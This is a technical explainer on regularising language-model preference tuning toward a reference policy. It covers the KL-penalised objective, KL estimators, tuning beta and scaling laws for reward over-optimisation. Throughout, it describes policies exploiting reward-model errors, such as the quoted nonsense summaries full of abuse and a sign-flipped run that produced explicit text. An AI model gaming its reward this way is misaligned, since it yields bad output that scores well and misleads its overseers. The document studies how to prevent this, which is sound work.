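# Regularising to the reference policy in language-model preference tuning, and its effect on reward over-optimisation

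## What the reference policy is and why training is tied to it

Preference tuning is a late stage of training a language model. It adjusts a model that already writes fluent text so that its responses score higher on a learned measure of what people prefer. The measure is imperfect, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to produce bad responses that score well. Most methods therefore tie the model to a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. They subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the tuned model moves away from that copy.

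In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy π is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy is written π_ref. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a penalty on the gap between π and π_ref as the most popular way, as of 2026, to regularise preference tuning.

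### From human choices to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. It then learns to imitate good responses that people have written to a set of prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is usually both the starting point for preference tuning and the reference policy.

Imitation is limited because good demonstrations cost a lot and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. So developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered about 65,000 such comparisons between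 summaries of Reddit posts. Even with careful training, the labellers' judgements were noisy. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

To turn choices into a score, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden number, its reward r(x,y), and makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the difference:

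P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 4 raises it to 98%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The preference model also assumes that everyone shares one reward scale and that preferences are never circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists both as assumptions that real data break: annotators differ from one another, and people do prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide each comparison.

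The reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the supervised model by adding an output that produces a single number, then trained it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over pairs with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l. Its output is the proxy reward, which training maximises. The quality that people actually want is the gold reward. The two can differ, and in this case the proxy was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger of the study's reward models scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, close to the 84% for human judges. But when the edits also shortened the summary, it scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, against 76% for people.

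The reference policy is used in the last step, policy optimisation. In this step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Methods such as DPO start from the same objective but train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

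The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, taken over responses sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

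The KL divergence penalises a policy much more for adopting a response that is improbable under the reference than for dropping one, because it averages over the policy's responses, not the reference's. Suppose the reference gives some response a probability of 0.01. A policy that produces this response every time has a KL of log 100, about 4.6 nats. A policy that never produces it, and keeps the other responses in proportion, has a KL of about 0.01 nats.

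Training then seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and the policy's responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in this form, with the reason that a policy maximising the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The number β is an exchange rate: moving one more nat from the reference is worthwhile only if it brings at least β more units of reward.

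This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Put this expression in place of r in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

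β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*, which makes the divergence zero. This policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, gives an equivalent derivation and states that it assumes the policy can be any distribution. A neural network only approaches the optimum after a limited amount of training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tested how close it gets, using a known reward for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β), then compared it with the result of reinforcement learning.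 A significant gap remained after two million training samples, but longer training largely closed it.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the odds between two responses:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β).

When β is large, the exponential is close to 1 and the reference's odds barely change. Smaller values of β let modest differences in reward outweigh the reference, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to whichever response scores highest. A response that the reference gives zero probability stays at zero however well it scores. The formula depends only on differences in reward, which are all that Bradley-Terry data can supply. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β means little without the spread of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to have mean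 0 and variance 1 on the reference's samples, partly to keep the scale of the rewards consistent.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A is dull, B is good, and C exploits an error in the reward model. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 4, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C far too high, and the reference policy rarely produces C.

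At β = 1 the three weights are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.29 × e¹ = 0.79 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55. Dividing each by their sum, 2.03, gives probabilities of 0.34, 0.39 and 0.27. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
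| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 3.72 | −0.85 | 3.9 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4.6 |

The proxy reward climbs all the way down the table. The gold reward rises a little, from 0.28 to 0.32, and then collapses. Reward over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, and in this example it sets in just above β = 2. (Lowering β stands in here for training longer; later experiments trace the same rise and fall in real models.)

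At first, most of the probability that leaves A goes to B, where proxy and gold agree. The exponential weights C far more heavily than B, but C starts with so little probability that the effect stays small for a while. The odds of C against A are about 1:9 at β = 2 and about 43:1 at β = 0.5.

The penalty delays the effect of the reward model's mistake but doesn't correct it. Even the best β, about 2.3, gives a gold reward of only 0.32. If the reward model had scored C correctly at −1, lowering β would raise the gold reward steadily towards 1. The right penalty strength therefore depends on how wrong the reward model is, and on whether its errors are on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

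### Where the penalty came from, and the reasons for it

Tying training to a reference policy is older than preference tuning. Control theorists had studied agents that maximise a reward but are penalised for deviating from a prior policy, a field called KL control. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended this approach to fine-tuning neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy as the prior, and tuned another on a reward based on music-theory rules. They described the rules as incomplete and used the prior so that the data would supply what the rules left out. Tuning cut the share of excessively repeated notes from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the results to the original network's melodies. A network tuned on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy gave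 its notes about the same probability as notes picked at random.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to language models tuned on human preferences. They tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and adjusted β during training so that the policy ended about 10 nats from the reference for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. This allowed distance is called a KL budget. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats means that the policy makes a typical token it generates about one and a half times as probable as the reference would. Stiennon and colleagues then used the supervised summariser as the reference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, also penalised divergence from a supervised model, this time for general instructions, to reduce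 over-optimisation of the reward model.

The main reason for the penalty is still that a reward model learns from responses that resemble the reference policy's, so its scores may not be reliable on other responses. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised a policy against an early reward model and printed its summaries. The policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of abuse and a plea for help. Its summary of a post about an employee who watches Netflix all day also contained "stubbornly postponees" and much of the same abuse. The summaries kept the rough gist of each post, but the policy had found a handful of phrases that the reward model scored highly and used them everywhere.

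Fluency and diversity are further reasons, and a little algebra separates them. The penalty term splits into two parts:

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)].

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its responses are, so this part rewards variety. The other part rewards text that the reference finds probable, which for a language model means text that reads like language. Early experiments tried each part without the other. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the sentiment reward with an entropy bonus and no reference, and got strings of loosely cheerful words with no grammar. With neither part, two samples for the same prompt were nearly identical gibberish. Jaques and colleagues tried the reference's log-probability without the entropy term. The optimal policy then makes a single fixed choice at every step, so they had to add randomness back afterwards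 to get varied melodies, although listeners liked those as much as the melodies from the best version with the full penalty.

Fluent text can still be awful. During Ziegler and colleagues' work on GPT-2, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy tied to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy soon answered every prompt with sexually explicit text in good English. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

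The last reason would hold even if the reward model were perfect. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that maximising reward without a penalty has a degenerate solution, which puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a better reward prevents it, because any probability on a second-best response lowers the average reward. They partly accept that a person who asks for a summary only wants the best one, but argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Raheja and Pochhi add a concern about fairness. If a small majority of annotators prefers one kind of answer, the unpenalised optimum always gives that kind, and the model's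 behaviour no longer reflects the minority's preference.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior over responses, exp(r(x,y)/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, then π* is exactly the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training with the penalty amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution within a manageable family. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose internals the developer cannot access, includes a short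 proof of the equivalence.

On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. A strong penalty keeps the update modest, while a very weak one makes the update treat the observation as "absolute truth", as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it. A larger β therefore gives an unreliable reward model less weight, but it discounts every score by the same factor. In the three-response example, the proxy was reliable on A and B but badly wrong on C, so no single discount suits all three. Applying Bayes' rule to bad evidence gives a bad posterior, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

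Korbak and colleagues draw a practical distinction from this view between choosing a target distribution and reaching it. A developer can reach the same target by reinforcement learning or by leaving the model unchanged and filtering its outputs. Training can fail because the target is poor or because the model never reaches it. In the worked example, over-optimisation is entirely a fault of the target, since every row of the table is an exact optimum, and a better optimiser would only reach the bad policy sooner. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little help in choosing β. It also does not explain an earlier experimental finding that reward during training grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

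## How the penalty is computed in reinforcement learning

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, and a language model can produce far too many to list. Reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore estimate the penalty from the responses that the policy generates. The estimate takes a few lines of code, but it is easy to misuse, which can train the model on a different penalty from the intended one.

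### One training step

Once the policy has responded to a batch of prompts and the reward model has scored the responses, the trainer runs both the policy and the reference over these same responses to get the probability of each token already there. Log-probabilities of tokens add up to the log-probability of the response, so the log ratio splits into one term per token:

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)],

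where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Suppose that β = 0.05 and the policy gave a token probability 0.6 where the reference gives 0.3. The penalty on that token is 0.05 × log 2, about 0.035. With the two probabilities swapped, the policy would get a bonus of the same size. Only the average over many responses has to be positive.

Ziegler and colleagues, and later the InstructGPT team, updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They subtracted each token's penalty from the reward at that token and added the reward model's score at the end of the response. Another network, the critic, predicts the remaining reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A token's advantage includes the penalties on later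 tokens, so a token that leads to text that is improbable under the reference policy loses reward for that text as well as for itself.

The reference model needs one extra forward pass over every response and a second set of weights in memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. Training the policy takes several times as much memory, because it also involves storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which a frozen model doesn't need. PPO's critic uses more memory and computation than the reference, because it is usually as large as the policy and must also be trained. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), has no critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the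 standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Three estimators

The log ratio is the plainest estimate of the KL divergence from a single sample. John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described two alternatives in a blog post, and his names for all three have stuck. With ρ = π_ref/π,

k1 = log(π/π_ref) = −log ρ,
k2 = ½(log(π/π_ref))²,
k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

If a policy answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and the reference gives each answer probability 0.5, the true KL divergence is 0.193 nats.

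| Estimator | Value on "yes" | Value on "no" | Average under the policy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true divergence, while k2 comes out too low. k3 is never negative and here varies much less than k1, because the added term ρ − 1 averages to zero and tends to offset the swings in the log ratio. This lower variance depends on the two distributions being close. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimators on a narrow bell curve measured against a wide one, with a true divergence of 1.13. Over four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3, which has infinite variance in this case, averaged between 0.66 and 0.98.

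The trainer can also reduce the noise by calculating the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exactly at each position, since both models already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proved that the resulting estimate is unbiased and never noisier than k1. In their sentiment-tuning experiments, the corresponding gradient estimate also made training steadier.

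### Why placement changes the gradient

PPO puts the penalty in the reward. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term and computes its gradient by automatic differentiation, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, explains. DeepSeek chose the k3 estimator of the KL divergence because it is unbiased, but its gradient can still be biased.

The policy affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k on a given response, and it changes how often that response occurs. By the product rule,

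∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y|x)].

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more probable. Differentiating k as a loss gives only the first term, because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed. Putting k in the reward gives only the second term, because the algorithm treats rewards as fixed. The full gradient includes both terms, unless one of them is zero.

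In the yes/no example, if the policy's only parameter is the log odds of "yes", the true gradient of the KL divergence is 0.222. Because the gradient is positive, the penalty pushes the probability of "yes" back down towards the reference.

| Estimator | Gradient when placed in the reward | Gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

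k1 is correct in the reward and useless as a loss. The reference's log-probability is a constant, so it vanishes on differentiation, and what remains averages zero. k2 gives a poor estimate of the divergence but exactly the right gradient as a loss. k3 in the reward has the wrong sign here. It is largest on "no", which the policy already produces too rarely, so subtracting it from the reward makes "no" rarer still.

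As a loss, k3 pushes in the right direction but follows the gradient of a different quantity. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that it minimises KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. The best policy under the swapped penalty is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y)),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier three-response example, response C exploited an error in the reward model, and the ordinary penalty at β = 2 held it to a probability of 0.06. The swapped penalty at the same β lets it reach 0.46, and the mean gold reward falls from 0.32 to −0.27. The swapped divergence averages over the reference's responses, and C is hardly ever among them.

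Liu and colleagues found the same weakness by examining how strongly the loss pushes on each response. The correct push is proportional to −log ρ, but k3 used as a loss gives 1 − ρ, which can never exceed 1. If the policy makes a response 100 times as probable as the reference does, the correct value is 4.6 and k3 gives 0.99. If the policy makes a response 100 times less probable, the correct value is −4.6 and k3 gives −99, which can cause very large updates.

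### What happened in training

Using k3 as a loss may give similar results to the correct gradient while the policy stays close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001 and found much the same trade-off between reward and KL with either method. They then trained the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion one, starting with the two distributions far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 as a loss reduced it little. Gradients that also counted each token's effect on later tokens did better still. A loss computed token by token omits that effect, whichever estimator it uses.

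Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 both in the reward and as a loss while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. Using k1 as a loss made several runs unstable, presumably because it adds only noise. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 as a loss, and k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over k3 as a loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

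Liu and colleagues' benchmark results suggest the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at β = 0.5 and found that k2 as a loss held the policy closer to the reference and reduced the swings in reward. But the model trained with k2 averaged 29.6 on mathematics benchmarks, against 31.4 with k3 and 41.4 with no penalty. This is probably because their β was much larger, and properly enforcing a penalty that is already too strong lowers scores further. Their k2 loss is also equivalent to k1 in the reward only if the whole response counts as a single action, but a token-by-token loss treats each token as a separate action. Both teams used verifiable rewards, from a checker that compares the final answer with the correct one, so their experiments show which versions enforce the penalty and train stably, but not how well each one limits over-optimisation of a learned reward model.

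PPO and GRPO can also take several updates from one batch, so the responses come from a slightly older policy, π_old. Weighting each sample by π/π_old corrects for this. PPO applies the weight to the whole reward, including the penalty, but Liu and colleagues found that implementations with a separate KL loss usually omit it from that loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplied k3 by this weight and reported more stable convergence. The weight corrects the gradient even at the first update, when it equals 1, because it depends on the policy, so differentiating its product with k3 gives both terms of the product rule.

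Other fixes keep the loss term but replace its gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. For diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable only with k2. None of these fixes had become standard by late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, warns that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses k3 as a loss, and advises putting the KL term in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected version.

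Because GRPO puts the penalty in a separate loss, dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation rescales them but not the penalty, so the penalty's effective strength varies from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues give the example of four responses with rewards alternating between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Normalisation turns these into advantages of about −0.87 and 0.87. A meaningless difference in reward then outweighs a penalty that would have far exceeded it on the original scale.

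### Setting β, or letting a controller set it

InstructGPT's developers compared fixed values of β by having people rate the resulting models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

Ziegler and colleagues had a different difficulty with a fixed β. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they held every run to the same KL budget, KL_target, by updating β after each batch:

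e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)
β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t).

The error e_t is the relative distance from the target, and clip keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a policy at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but clip reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 batches to double.

A controller this slow can fall behind and then overcorrect. In one experiment from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive β starting at 0.05 gained reward at first, then lost it midway through training because the policy had already moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on a visual-reasoning agent, tries to avoid this with a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is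 changing. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that most developers now use a small fixed β or no penalty, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller. A controller keeps the policy within a KL budget, but developers still have to choose the size of that budget.

### PPO's own limit, and a proposal to merge the two

PPO also restrains the policy in a way that has nothing to do with the reference. With w = π/π_old for a given token and Â for its advantage, PPO maximises

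min(w · Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â).

Once a token with a positive advantage is more than 1 + ε times as probable as it was when the batch was sampled, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Likewise, once a token with a negative advantage is less than 1 − ε times as probable as it was at sampling, lowering its probability further does not increase the objective. This keeps the policy in a trust region, where advantages measured on the old policy's responses are still reasonably accurate.

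Clipping limits how far the policy can move from π_old in each batch, but π_old is updated with every batch, so small changes can add up without limit. A token that became 20% more probable in each of 20 batches would end up 38 times as probable, without any batch exceeding the clipping limit of ε = 0.2. The reference penalty limits this total change by measuring distance from the fixed reference policy. It is easy to confuse with the adaptive KL penalty in the original PPO paper, an alternative to clipping that measures distance from π_old.

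He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two limits increasingly conflict. The policy has to stay near both π_ref and π_old, and as these drift apart the region near both shrinks. They propose a single objective with two KL penalties:

E[Â] − η · [α · KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_old)].

Here η is the overall strength of the penalties and α is the share that goes to the reference. The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two models, proportional to π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α). This equivalence leads to a training method called DAR, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, each weighted by (π_ref/π_old)^α · exp(Â/η). Across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4-Turbo preferred DAR's responses to the starting model's 92.4% of the time on average,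 against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of DAR's gain over GRPO came from summarisation, and the two methods scored almost the same on harmlessness.

Part of that gain may come from a weaker reference penalty. If training runs until the policy stops changing, π and π_old coincide and the second penalty vanishes. The final policy is then proportional to π_ref · exp(Â/(αη)), which is the ordinary optimum with β = αη. At α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, two of the values that He and colleagues tested, β would be only 0.005. They plot reward against KL and find DAR ahead at every level, but for DAR they plot the α-weighted mixture of the two divergences, which leaves out most of its distance from the starting model. Even a small reference term has some effect, since when they set α to zero, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end-of-text marker.

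## How true quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference

To choose a KL budget, a developer needs to know how the gold reward changes as the policy moves away from the reference. Measuring this with people is expensive, because they must judge many new responses from the policy for each point on the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, so the whole curve could be traced cheaply. Many later studies copied this design.

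### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. The policy usually started from a supervised fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which was also the reference. They shifted and scaled the gold reward so that scores for the reference's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

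They optimised against each proxy in two ways. The first was PPO, with a reference penalty in only one experiment. The second was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves below are averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole answer slightly above the sponge, so even the gold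 reward in these experiments is a stand-in for what people want.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves from the reference

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling has a formula, so nobody has to estimate it from samples. Rank all the reference's possible responses by proxy reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single response from the reference, u is uniform. For the best of n responses, u has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must all rank below it. The divergence is the average log of this density over the selected responses:

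KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n. (The formula assumes that responses never repeat or tie. When they do, the true divergence is smaller.)

The divergence is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sampling sixty times as many responses increases it by only about 4 nats.

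### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d = √KL. It rose and then fell, and simple formulas fitted the averages well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference. The coefficient a governs the early rise and b the later decline, and both vary with the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then checked it in a new experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the reference, because its slope becomes infinite there. The proxy reward kept climbing, roughly in proportion to d at larger distances, but the researchers found no formula that fitted it satisfactorily. Policies trained with DPO show a similar rise and fall in quality.

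The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), with KL = a²/(4b²) and a gain of a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

log d = a/b − 1, with KL = e^(2(a/b − 1)) and a gain of b·e^(a/b − 1).

The formulas also predict that enough optimisation past the peak leaves the policy no better than the reference. Best-of-n sampling loses all its gain at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times the KL of its own peak.

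Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curves mainly to two kinds of error in the proxy. The first is noise. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing responses by proxy reward selects equally for quality and for favourable errors. Each extra unit of proxy reward therefore brings half a unit of gold reward on average. This noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. The reversal needs a second kind of error, which appears when the policy produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues link the noise to the coefficient a and the second kind of error to b. This is plausible, but the curves alone don't establish it,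 since two fitted coefficients could also absorb other errors.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, true quality peaked higher and further from the reference. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could be kept the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The KL at the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest fall in b moves the peak a long way. If a/b rises from 2 to 3, for instance, the KL at the peak rises from about 7 nats to about 55.

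Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found large benefits from increasing proxy size, in a different setting. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one. They trained policies with online DPO, which keeps generating new pairs of responses from the current policy. A larger language model trained on readers' votes supplied the gold ratings, which they expressed as Elo scores, as in chess. Among proxies that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the 14-billion-parameter one produced the best 4-billion-parameter policy, so it can help to use a proxy larger than the policy it trains.

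Gao and colleagues' proxies also all improved with more data beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once left it unchanged.

The evidence is mixed on whether a developer can skip these experiments and choose the proxy with the best validation accuracy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence in favour, since proxies with equal validation loss held up about equally well under best-of-n sampling, whatever their size and amount of data. Raychev and colleagues found evidence against. One of their proxies agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of validation pairs partway through its training and on 82.3% later, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict were also more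 accurate than those that answered directly, yet the direct ones trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. This second result may partly reflect a shared bias, because the gold model also answered directly. When another judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the direct proxies' policies 42 times, which is close to chance.

Validation accuracy is measured on responses written before optimisation begins, so it should predict results better when the policy stays close to the reference. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that, in PPO, a moderate reference penalty strengthened the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. A very large penalty weakened the correlation again and limited the reward.

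Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. When Raychev and colleagues used a proxy that reasoned before its verdict, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion policy at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of runs lasting about 460 steps. But these peaks are given in training steps rather than KL, so the larger policies may have reached a similar distance from the reference sooner.

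Developers can also replace the proxy as the policy moves. Suppose that they divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each on fresh comparisons. If a and b stay the same throughout, each stage gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k stages together gain

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Using new reward models therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it. It assumes that d is additive across stages, and it must fail when k is large enough, because log k grows without limit.

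### Why a KL budget does not carry over between methods

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* puts the difference in Gao and colleagues' curves at about tenfold. Best-of-n sampling only selects among the reference's outputs, so its KL divergence from the reference grows with the logarithm of n. PPO updates the policy at every step, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

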